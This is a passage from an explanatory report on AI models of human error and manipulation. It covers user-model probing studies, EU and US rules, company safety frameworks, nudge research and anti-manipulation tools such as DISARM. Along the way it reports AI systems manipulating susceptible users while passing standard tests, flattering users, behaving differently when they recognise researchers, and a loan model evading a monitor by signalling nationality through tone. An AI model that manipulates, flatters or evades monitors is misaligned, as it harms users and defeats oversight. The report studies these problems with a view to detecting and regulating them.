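Many studies of this kind use probes, which are small programs that predict a trait from a network's internal activity. A successful probe may prove little, because the user's words are also in that activity. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared the results of four influential probing studies, including one on users' demographics, with what a program could predict from the text alone. Some of the studies' claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

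Changing a model's internal activity and observing the effect is a stronger test. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three open models multiple-choice questions about 13 traits of the user in a conversation, including income, emotional state and trust in AI. They then compressed the model's guesses into 128 numbers, which they could edit and write back into the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, these edits changed the model's answer about the chosen trait 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random edits of the same size.

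But the edits also changed the model's answers about the other 12 traits 37% of the time on average. Removing a model's belief that a user is trusting would therefore probably disturb its other beliefs about the user, including some it needs to give good help. Holmov and colleagues could edit the model's belief about whether the user meant well, and this affected how readily the model refused harmful requests. A developer who removed the user model to prevent manipulation could therefore weaken other safeguards.

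Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested separation more directly. They gave models conversations that hinted at two of three user traits (race, gender and age), then asked for film recommendations. In three models, they tried to remove the internal signal for one trait without affecting the other. In 7 of 18 settings, this significantly reduced the targeted stereotyped recommendations, but recommendations linked to the other trait stayed the same in only 3 of those 7. Telling a model to ignore demographics often worked less well and sometimes made the stereotyping worse.

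Yan and colleagues also can't tell whether they removed the information or just kept it from showing in the recommendations. Some of that information may have been useful, since a child benefits from films suited to their age.

None of these studies tested whether a network separates its knowledge of people's errors from its choice of what to say, and guesses about age or gender aren't a bias model. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) comes closer. It examines the internals of models that recommend flights, and separately decodes what the model believed about the user's preferences and how it would choose among the flights. The paper points out that wrong beliefs can lead to the same choices as right ones, so a developer can't tell from good recommendations that the beliefs behind them are sound. But finding both in a network doesn't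 make it easy to keep the beliefs from affecting the choices, because a useful assistant has to base its choices on its beliefs about the user.

A model's expectations about how the user will react are even closer to what a manipulator needs. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle (2026), in *Beyond the Assistant Turn*, propose testing for these expectations by having the model write the user's next message. The results may depend on who runs the test. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *user awareness in frontier models*, found that leading models can behave differently when they recognise the user as a particular AI researcher, for example by being less suspicious of potentially harmful requests. A researcher testing whether a model exploits gullible users might therefore see different behaviour from what those users see.

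Developers could instead build the separation around the network. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) describes a system that removes inessential clues about who is asking, finds the answer, and then adapts the presentation to the user. This keeps the user's identity from changing the facts they get. It suits questions with the same answer for everyone, such as the boiling point of water, but someone who asks whether to leave their job needs an answer that depends on who they are. The last step could also still present a correct answer in a way that exploits the user.

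## What do laws and company policies forbid?

Lawmakers can forbid people to exploit human error without finding the part of a network that models it. For the vending machine, they could forbid the seller to study the customer's impatience (knowledge), keep the purchase records that reveal it (data), light up the crisps whenever it is strongest (technique), or harm the customer by doing so (harm). Most rules now in force in Europe and the United States restrict techniques, some only when the technique does serious harm. A few restrict data, and hardly any restrict knowledge of how people err.

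### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act lists practices that have been illegal since February 2025. To show that someone has broken its ban on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), an authority has to establish four things:

- Someone sold, supplied or used an AI system.
- The system used subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques had the aim or the effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decided something they otherwise would not have.
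- The decision caused significant harm to someone, or was reasonably likely to.

The technique must also plausibly cause the decision, and the decision must plausibly cause the harm. Offenders face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* describes manipulative techniques as typically exploiting cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or a person's situation. The Commission also counts influence that people notice but can't resist as manipulative, so a guilt trip could qualify.

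The Commission interprets "purposefully" to cover techniques that "objectively aim" to control behaviour, whatever the provider intended. It gives the example of a system that learns manipulation by gaming human feedback. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban applies without any intention to manipulate. But the Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable precautions against serious harm. Flattery that a chatbot picks up from user ratings may or may not qualify for this exemption. The guidelines are non-binding, as the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) acknowledges, so the EU's Court of Justice could still rule that "purposefully" requires intent, as the word seems to. That would exempt a chatbot that learned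 to exploit people because its training rewarded it for doing so.

The Commission judges whether a technique impairs decisions by considering how it would affect an average person who is reasonably well informed and observant, a test borrowed from consumer law. This legal model of human rationality used to look rather optimistic, but in 2024 the Court ruled that cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's judgement. Where manipulation is tailored to one person, authorities may consider its effect on that person instead.

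The AI Act's requirement of significant harm excludes the most cases from its ban on manipulation. The Commission calls it manipulation when a system secretly reads shoppers' emotions and offers them more expensive products when they are most likely to buy. A vending machine that lights up the crisps when a customer is least able to wait does much the same thing, but buying a packet of crisps is not a significant harm, so the machine would probably be legal under the Act. Authorities consider the number of people affected when they assess harm, but the effect on each individual must also be significant. A system that tricked ten million people out of €5 each would take €50 million and might still fall outside the ban. Ordinary consumer law has no such threshold and might prohibit it.

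The same condition allows helpful uses. The Commission accepts a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and fake phishing emails that exploit employees' biases to train them. It also accepts common advertising, although much of it works on people's biases. The Commission says lawful persuasion is open about its aims, gives accurate information and helps people judge for themselves. Many advertisements don't fit that description. A perfume advertisement, for example, gives almost no information. Such advertisements are legal under the AI Act mostly because they do little harm.

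### Whose weaknesses count?

A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority has to show a serious distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but not that the system impaired an informed decision. The Commission's examples include a game that studies how each child plays and uses unpredictable rewards to keep them playing compulsively, and an algorithm that advertises predatory loans in poor postcodes.

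This list of vulnerabilities covers far fewer weaknesses than a system could learn to exploit. It leaves out loneliness, because anyone can be lonely. It also leaves out targeting based on what phone someone owns, how large their city is or how often they travel, even if these generally reflect income. A learned model could identify impulsive buyers from such details. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained singled out users who seemed gullible or over-reliant on it, and neither trait is on the list. The general ban on manipulation can still cover these cases, but an authority then also has to prove that the person's decision was impaired.

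There is little enforcement to judge by so far. Denmark's regulator, Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including some in telemarketing, in September 2026 (*Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). Its guide to the manipulation ban, *Vejledning om forbud mod AI, der anvender skadelige manipulerende teknikker*, divides the test into six conditions and states that most of them are hard to separate in practice.

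The EU has also added narrower bans to Article 5. One, in force since 2 December 2026, prohibits AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A violation of this ban is easier to establish than whether a chatbot impaired someone's judgement, because an authority can look at the image and ask the person shown whether they consented.

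### Interfaces, profiles and prices

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users, or that otherwise seriously impair free and informed choice. It applies only to platforms, so it doesn't cover an ordinary shop selling its own goods on its own website. It also excludes practices that consumer or data protection law already governs.

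The European Commission proposed to close this gap on 11 November 2026 with the Digital Fairness Act. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, so none of it is law. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes its main provisions:

| Restricts | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Technique | No trader may run an interface likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, and an annex lists designs that are always illegal |
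| Data | No advertising based on profiles of people the trader knows to be minors, or on sensitive data such as health |
| Harm | No harmful personalised prices based on profiles of people the trader knows to be minors or vulnerable |

The Commission could add designs to the annex without new legislation, and could itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for some large cross-border infringements. The rules would apply a year after the act enters into force.

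The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act treats vulnerability more broadly than the AI Act does, recognising that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable, not just membership of a group. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) welcomes this recognition but leaves open whether the proposal will protect people well from personalised prices or in their dealings with AI agents.

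The option the Commission preferred in its impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, but the proposed article on advertising doesn't contain one. In *Digital Fairness Act*, Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) had called in May for rules against all forms of manipulative and addictive design, arguing that business models built on engagement predictably produce it.

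The rule on prices also has the dual-use problem. It applies only if the trader knows "with reasonable certainty" that a customer is a minor or vulnerable. Traders don't have to collect more data to find out, which is sensible because a trader who checked every customer for vulnerability would be building the model that an exploiter wants. But a pricing algorithm could learn from clicks to charge impulsive or distressed people more without labeling anyone as vulnerable, and the trader could truthfully say they didn't know who was vulnerable.

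Restrictions on data have a similar limit. They give special protection to health records and political opinions, but not to records of what someone bought and when, which were enough to reveal the vending machine customer's impatience.

### American cases and the click-to-cancel rule

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on a general ban on unfair or deceptive practices and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. That act covers online sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as consent to further charges. According to *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026), sellers must disclose the terms before taking payment details, get express consent and offer a simple way to stop the charges.

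In December 2022, the FTC announced that Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, would pay $245 million in refunds over dark patterns and a $275 million penalty over children's privacy. The agency alleged that the game's confusing buttons led players to buy things by accident, for example while waking the game from sleep mode. Epic had also locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their card companies.

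In a larger case, Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion ($1.5 billion in refunds and a $1 billion penalty) to settle claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their proper consent and made it hard to cancel. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad" internally. The company admitted no wrongdoing in the settlement.

In both cases the FTC could point to screens, clicks and internal documents, and it did not need to show that the company had a model of human error. Such evidence makes rules about interfaces relatively easy to enforce, but it works less well against a chatbot, because every conversation is different.

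In October 2024 the FTC also issued a general rule, known as click-to-cancel, that would have required every seller to make cancelling at least as easy as signing up. The agency was then receiving nearly 70 complaints a day about recurring charges, up from 42 in 2021. In July 2025, six days before companies had to comply, a federal appeals court struck the rule down because the FTC had skipped a required economic analysis. As Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding* explains, the ruling revived a 1973 rule that covers only plans in which a seller announces a shipment and sends it unless the customer declines.

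The FTC restarted its rulemaking in March 2026, but according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026), it published no draft and asked whether a new rule was needed. It can still bring cases under the 2010 act. In January 2026 it accused the website JustAnswer of advertising access for $1 to $5 and then charging up to $125 a month.

Some states and cities have gone further. Since 1 October 2026, New York City has required subscriptions to be as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*). Such a rule would have helped the gym members who kept paying after their last visit because the paperwork put them off cancelling, but it would not have corrected the overconfidence that led them to choose the monthly contract.

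Consent obtained through a dark pattern doesn't count as consent under privacy laws in California, Colorado and Connecticut. Under California's regulations, whether an interface is a dark pattern depends on its effect, not on what the business intended. The EU's guidelines apply a similar test to AI systems.

States have also begun to regulate AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to tell people in certain circumstances that they are talking to a machine. California also requires break reminders for users the company knows are minors. An earlier version of California's bill would have banned companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique slot machines use to hold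 people's attention. Legislators removed that ban, so the law mostly addresses disclosure and the most serious harms.

### What AI companies check for

Developers of the most capable models publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and explain how to test for them and what to do if a model has them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially and systematically in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. The company described the threshold as exploratory and said the addition put into practice its research on how generative AI manipulates people. That November, it reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold.

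In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. The first version of the framework, in 2023, had tracked persuasion alongside risks such as biological weapons, and the company rated GPT-4o a medium risk for persuasion in 2024. The revised framework tracks only abilities that could plausibly cause new kinds of severe harm that are measurable and either sudden or irreversible. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

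OpenAI's reasoning is consistent, since persuasion seldom kills thousands of people at once. But by that standard, many small exploitations would never count, and the AI Act's condition about harm has the same weakness. Within weeks of the change, OpenAI had to withdraw a GPT-4o update that flattered users. The old category might not have stopped the update, because it measured how well a model changes users' opinions, not how readily it agrees with them. DeepMind's threshold might not have stopped it either, since nobody was misusing the model.

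Persuasion tests also measure how far people's opinions move, which is different from whether people were exploited. The score doesn't show whether they responded to reasons or merely to the number of claims. A company could limit persuasive power and still miss a model that persuades poorly overall but has learned which few users to mislead.

### Proving an influence nobody noticed

Enforcing a rule against manipulation requires evidence that it happened, and the people affected often can't give a reliable account. In Anthropic's study, the analysts rarely mentioned the agent whose arguments they repeated. The researchers could measure the agent's influence only because they had flipped a coin to decide which side it would argue. An investigator who arrived afterwards would have found competent analysts giving sensible reasons for defensible choices.

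Targeting makes detection even harder. If a chatbot misleads only the 2% of users who seem susceptible, an investigator who reads one conversation each from 50 random users has a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible user. An investigator who poses as an ordinary customer will see good advice every time. This is why Williams and colleagues' chatbot passed standard tests.

Companies hold better evidence, because many of them run A/B tests and record the results. An authority with access to those results could compare how similar people responded to different versions, which comes close to showing the causal link that Article 5 requires. If one version sold more, the authority would still have to show that the extra purchases were mistakes, since a truthful warning can also raise sales.

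### Should anyone limit the release of models that predict people?

None of these laws and policies restricts a model just because it predicts human behaviour well. Binz and colleagues published Centaur and the data they trained it on, and there has been little public debate about whether to limit the release of such models.

One argument for limiting the publication of these models is that a developer can't recall a model after publishing it, and someone with a copy can search privately for the approach most likely to work on a victim. A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can record what people ask it and refuse suspicious requests.

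The case against limits is stronger for models of people in general. Decent predictors of familiar choices are cheap to train, so a manipulator could make their own. Nobody can withdraw the published science behind them either, including prospect theory's few short formulas. Sellers don't need the models or the science, because they can test displays on their customers. Limits would hinder manipulators less than researchers who want to check such models or use them to find out what people value. Namazova and colleagues found Centaur's weaknesses only because they could run it themselves.

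Unlike a general model, a model of a particular person depends mainly on a long record of that person's choices, which few outsiders have and a manipulator can't get from a textbook. Restricting who may collect, combine and sell such records would therefore hinder manipulators more than restricting general models would, and do less harm to science. How much it would protect people is uncertain, because the experiments on personalised persuasion didn't give models such records.

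## Can models of human error be used to protect people?

Someone who can predict people's mistakes can also try to prevent them. The fairness-seeking adversary in the trust game and the altered explanations that made people more accurate were small examples. Designers have three main ways to help, and each requires different knowledge. A nudge changes how options are presented, a boost teaches people to decide better, and a debiasing assistant points out or corrects an error as it happens.

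| Help | Example | What the designer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Nudge | Enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out | What people choose in each situation, and which choice is better for them |
| Boost | Teaching patients to read medical statistics | Which skill people lack, and how to teach it |
| Debiasing assistant | Warning someone that a chatbot is using false urgency | When an error is happening or about to happen |

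Someone who designs a nudge has to pick an outcome for other people, whereas a teacher of medical statistics can leave the choice of treatment to the patient.

### How large are the effects of nudges?

In 2022, Mertens and colleagues combined 447 measured effects of nudges from 212 publications. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle of a group to about the 67th percentile. But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published, which inflates such averages.

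*No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the same data. It combined several statistical models of publication bias, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. The average effect fell to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14. It was 0.00 for nudges that provide information and 0.01 for those that assist people, such as reminders. For nudges that change the structure of a choice, such as defaults, it was 0.12, but the evidence was too weak to say whether the true average was zero. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) also disputed the original reading of the data.

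Some nudges may work well even though the average effect is near zero. Maier and colleagues found signs that effects differed from study to study in every area except finance. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) reports that 91% of the published effects are positive. The corrections assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, which implies that many nudges backfired and that researchers didn't publish those results. The same data would also fit a pattern in which few nudges backfire, most do very little and some do a lot.

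Replication Index also calculates that, even under the critics' own models, the positive true effects of nudges average between 0.26 and 0.44. That average leaves out the negative effects, so it could be this high even if nudges had no effect on average. If true effects averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the positive half would average 0.40 and the negative half −0.40. A government that couldn't tell in advance which half a new nudge belonged to would gain nothing on average. A more useful estimate is that about 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again in an exact repetition.

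Any single average also combines very different results. The largest effect in the collection, 3.08 standard deviations, comes from a cafeteria where people ate more when they got bigger portions. Everyone who cleared their plate had the same score, so scores varied little, which made the standardised effect very large. Measured by the calories in the whole meal, the effect was about 0.80. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) argue in *Meaningless Means #2* that averages over such different results are often meaningless.

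In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2020) avoided missing unpublished studies by obtaining the complete records of two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to government services. The records covered 126 randomised trials with over 23 million people. The nudges, mostly letters and emails, raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by an average of 1.4 percentage points, from 17.2%. In 26 trials published in academic journals, the average gain was 8.7 points. The journal trials were smaller, with 484 people in a typical group compared with 10,006 in the nudge units' trials. Small trials need a large effect, or luck, to reach statistical significance, and DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a journal trial without a significant result had only about a 10% chance of being written up and published.

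A gain of 1.4 percentage points is small for each person but can be worth having. A redesigned letter to a million people would prompt 14,000 more of them to act, at almost no extra cost. The true gain may be somewhat lower. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, found what they call suggestive statistical evidence that unfavourable results were under-reported even in the nudge units' trials. Researchers can choose which outcome to emphasise after seeing the data, even when every trial is listed.

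### Would a better model make better nudges?

A good model of human bias should be able to tell which nudges work and which don't. Attempts to explain why some work better than others have had little success. Beermann, Enkmann and colleagues (2024), in *How Effective Are Digital Green Nudges?*, found that neither the type of nudge nor personalisation explained much of the variation in how well digital nudges encouraged sustainable behaviour. *Emotion Beyond Bias* describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies, in which no factor the researchers tested reliably predicted where nudges work.

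These analyses sort whole studies by broad labels such as "food" or "default", so they can't show how well a nudge would work if its designer had a model trained on the choices of the people it targets. The designer would probably need to know people's preferences as well as their errors. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that a nudge's success depends on whether people already wanted the option it favours, and *Scaling Nudges* (2025) looks at initial motivation as a source of the differences between 123 trials.

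Practical experience also seems to produce a fairly accurate model. DellaVigna and Linos asked people to predict the average effect of the nudge units' trials. The median guess was 4 percentage points, but nudge practitioners guessed 1.95, much closer to the actual average of 1.4.

Manipulation may be more powerful than the small effects of nudges suggest. Government teams mostly had to work with letters and emails, and could rarely change a default, which tends to have a larger effect. Companies have far more control over what their customers see, and they can learn from research on nudges. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* sorts interventions by which of six mental processes they target. If making healthy food easier to reach gets people to eat more of it, a company should be able to keep more subscribers by making its cancellation form harder to reach.

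### Teaching people to decide better

Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff set out the distinction between nudges and boosts in 2017 and proposed a rough test for telling them apart. An intervention was probably a nudge if people go back to their old behaviour once it is removed, and probably a boost if the improvement lasts, because people have kept the skill.

One of the best-known boosts teaches people to turn percentages into counts. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but gives a false alarm for 9% of healthy people. Many people who hear these figures think a positive result means the patient is probably ill. Out of 1,000 people, however, ten have the disease, and nine of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, about 89 also test positive. So only 9 of about 98 people with a positive result are ill, or roughly 9%. Researchers had to know that people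 neglect how rare a disease is to design this lesson, but a patient who learns it can check any claim of this kind, including one made by the teacher.

*Emotion Beyond Bias* predicts that nudges suit decisions that stay in place once made, such as enrolling in a pension, while boosts suit behaviour that people have to repeat, such as taking medicine every day. This would fit the synthesis of meta-analyses, where the average effect was 0.45 for the environment and 0.33 for food, but only 0.17 for health, and the true effect on health might be zero. However, the differences weren't statistically reliable, and nobody has tested the prediction directly. Some nudges also create lasting habits. After households stop getting reports on their energy use, the effect fades by only 10 to 20% a year.

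A computer can also work out what to teach, as in Callaway and colleagues' *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies* (2022). Participants planned routes through a network where each stop held a hidden gain or loss, and they could pay a small fee to look at a stop before setting off. Their choices of where to look reveal how they plan, because each look corresponds to thinking about one possible outcome.

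Suppose someone must choose between two routes. The first stop on each is equally likely to be worth 4 or −4, the last stop is equally likely to be worth 48 or −48, and looking at a stop before choosing costs 1. If they look at the first stop on one route, they can take that route when they see a 4 and the other when they see a −4. This gains them 2 on average, or 1 after the fee. Looking at the last stop instead gains them 24 on average, or 23 after the fee. A person who plans step by step from their current position will waste looks on early stops, which have little effect on the total.

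Callaway and colleagues used a program to calculate the best way to plan, taking into account the effort of gathering information. They built a tutor that gave people feedback on how they planned. People who practised with the tutor improved more than people who had conventional training. The benefit lasted beyond the training session and carried over to a harder task.

The designers needed a task with a known score but not a catalogue of biases, because the tutor's standard came from a model of good planning. In the game everyone wants more points, so the program can calculate where it is best to look. A tutor for career choices would have no such score, so it couldn't mark people's answers, but it could still teach them to consider where a path leads before worrying about the first step.

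### Correcting false beliefs in conversation

Some debiasing assistants work by argument. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then answered that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief fell by about 20% on average, so someone who began at 80 on a 100-point scale would end at about 64. The effect lasted at least two months. A 2025 replication by Boissin and colleagues found that the conversations also reduced belief when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

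This assistant needed hardly any knowledge of human error. It had information about what each person believed and why, and it had more facts than they did. When Costello and colleagues later varied the assistant's instructions, they found that it worked because it used facts and evidence. This matches the large experiments on political persuasion, in which the number of factual claims mattered much more than psychological technique.

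The method can also do harm. In 2026, Costello and other colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory, and it raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. But when they told it to use only accurate information, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. This rule hampers the harmful use more than the helpful one, which is rare among safeguards researchers have tried. It works for conspiracy theories because most of the facts count against them. It would do less to stop a salesman who can choose which true facts to mention.

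### Warning people during a conversation

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested DISARM, an assistant that points out manipulation and lets the user decide how to respond. It sits on top of an ordinary chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot could be manipulative. A small tag then appears under any reply that uses emotional, cognitive or social pressure. If the user clicks on the reply, DISARM highlights the phrase, names the tactic, and explains how it may be affecting them and what hidden aim it may serve. A summary keeps count for the whole conversation.

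The researchers chose this design after interviewing 12 people who had tried an earlier version. The interviewees liked the tags because they took no effort to read, but hardly used a panel that listed every tactic in detail.

In the main experiment, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing their money. The researchers had told the chatbot to steer them towards a harmful belief, such as one favouring risky investments, and to hide this. On a 100-point scale, people moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction.

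People who saw the warnings also thought much less of the chatbot's intentions, rating them 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. Their view of its competence fell less. But people with DISARM still went along with the conversation in about 40% of their messages, and they disputed the chatbot's claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives. Those who went along more often tended to move further towards the harmful belief, though they may have been easier to persuade in the first place.

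These are large effects, but the experiment leaves out two comparisons. Nobody used DISARM with an honest chatbot, so we don't know whether the interface would also discourage people from taking good advice. No group saw the opening notice without the tags and explanations, so the warning alone may have caused most of the effect. Smith and colleagues measured beliefs only before and immediately after the conversation, so we also don't know how long the protection lasts. People might start to ignore the tags after a few weeks, as they do with other security warnings.

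The greater difficulty is that DISARM's interface displayed tactics the chatbot had planned before writing each reply, so it didn't detect anything itself. A real manipulative chatbot won't supply its plan. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, they agreed only moderately, scoring 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model given the same task scored 0.01 to 0.11 against their labels, barely better than guessing.

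Even a good detector could stop working once developers trained a chatbot against it. When a monitor penalised the loan model for any mention of nationality, the model similarly learned to signal it through tone.

Smith and colleagues raise a further risk, which they call a "protective honeypot". Warnings may reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a chatbot they should abandon. Their experiment required people to send at least seven messages, so it couldn't show how many would have left.

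### Finding manipulation in records of choices

An observer could also look for manipulation in what people do. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fit neural networks with only four internal units to people's choices in the bandit task and the go/no-go task. Networks this small are easier to interpret than the learner models that adversaries have trained against.

Their method relies on fixed points. If someone keeps choosing the same option and never gets a reward, the network predicts that their preference will drift and then settle at a level called the fixed point. The fixed point for one option was −0.24 in ordinary play and 1.11 when an adversary controlled the rewards. If we read these figures as log-odds, the probability of one of the two choices rose from 44% to 75%. George and colleagues found no such shift in how people responded to rewards. This makes sense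 if the adversary works mainly by hiding rewards, as Dezfouli and colleagues' did, because people then draw the wrong conclusions from going unrewarded.

George and colleagues propose that auditors fit such a network to each user's records and raise an alarm when the fixed point moves outside its natural range. This would help regulators, since victims of manipulation often don't notice it. But an alarm would show only that something had changed how a person chooses. A shop that improves a product will also change how customers respond to a single disappointment. The auditor would need records of similar people who weren't being manipulated, and would still have to judge whether the change was harmful.

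The networks also predicted who would be most affected. A person's fixed point before any manipulation had a correlation of −0.60 with their susceptibility, which accounts for about 36% of the variation in susceptibility. Some of this correlation may come from how susceptibility is measured. If it means how far someone's fixed point moves, people who start furthest from the adversary's target have the most room to move, even if they are no more gullible than others.

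George and colleagues suggest using these predictions to identify people at risk before any manipulation begins. A manipulator could use the same predictions to choose targets. With a correlation of 0.60 and bell-shaped distributions, the tenth of users with the highest predicted susceptibility would be about 1.05 standard deviations more susceptible than average. The platform already has the necessary records, while an outside auditor would have to ask for them. Auditors could reduce this danger by checking for drift across a large group without scoring individuals, but they would then miss a system that misleads only a few people.

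### Who decides which choices are errors?

Protecting people from error requires judging what counts as an error. The National Academies describe research on rational inattention, which holds that a choice that looks irrational may be the best available once we count the time and effort of gathering information. Suppose someone renews their insurance every year without comparing prices. A comparison would take two hours and save £20. If they value their time at more than £10 an hour, renewing is sensible, and an assistant would be wrong to nag them about status quo bias. Their purchase records would look the same whether renewing was sensible or a mistake.

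Some kinds of help depend more than others on a judgement about what people should choose. A default pension contribution assumes that most employees save too little. A chatbot that fact-checks claims about the moon landings assumes only that the landings happened. DISARM assumes that people don't want to be steered by a hidden agenda, which is hard to dispute. A lesson in statistics assumes that people want to understand their test results. Designers who can't justify a judgement about what people should choose can still offer help that doesn't require one.

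Critics of nudging call it paternalism, because an official or a company decides what is good for adults and uses their habits to bring it about. Defenders often reply that people can still choose otherwise, which is true but incomplete, because a default works largely on people who won't get round to changing it. A better defence is that somebody has to set the default, and it may as well be one most people would want on reflection.

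Telling people about a nudge answers part of the objection, though it is not the same as getting their permission. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, nudges work about as well when people are told about them. If so, an honest designer has little reason to hide one. But *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) calls for more varied research on the question, so it is too early to say that nudges remain as effective in every setting when they are disclosed.

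Consent is more convincing when people choose the protection themselves. Someone who knows they overspend can ask an assistant to hold any purchase over £100 for a day. The assistant enforces the user's own view of what counts as a mistake, and the user can change the rule. But this works best for people who already know their weaknesses. The gym members who expected to go 9.5 times a month would have seen no need for an assistant that tracked their visits. An assistant could show them their attendance record and offer to switch them to a pass, which gives them a reason to switch and leaves the decision to them.

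User control has a weakness too, because someone can exploit it at the moment of temptation. An overspender who can cancel the one-day delay with one click will probably do so, but if nothing can cancel it, the assistant may stop them from buying a plane ticket to a funeral. A compromise is to let people tighten a rule immediately but loosen it only after a delay, with an exception for emergencies, which the designer has to define.

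Another worry is dependence. People who rely on an assistant to catch their mistakes may stop looking for them, and will be less prepared when the assistant is wrong or absent. The analysts who repeated their AI agent's arguments did make fewer errors with its help, but few of them noticed how much it also shaped their conclusions. Boosts address dependence most directly, because the person keeps the skill. But they take time and effort, and nobody can learn enough to check every contract, diagnosis and news story. A sensible division would be to teach the skills people need often, including when to distrust an assistant, and to leave rare or tedious checks to a machine.

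The assistant's owner may still have no reason to protect the people who use it. A gym that corrected a typical member's forecast would lose $38.30 a month, the difference between the cost of the monthly contract and the cost of passes. It has no financial reason to offer that help, but it does have one to offer an assistant that encourages people to sign up. An independent assistant that charged $5 a month would leave the same member $33.30 a month better off. But the member would have to believe they needed it, and Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example shows that people who learn how a firm profits from their mistakes may use that knowledge to get a better deal from the same firm.

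Consent doesn't remove this conflict of interest, because people can agree to use an assistant without knowing what its company earns from their choices. Control helps more if users can take their records to another assistant or have a second one check the first. Boosts help most, since a skill someone learns from a company also works on that company's offers, which may be why companies seldom teach such skills. DISARM would work as it did in the experiment only if it had the chatbot's own plans, and a company that profits from the manipulation would have to hand them over.
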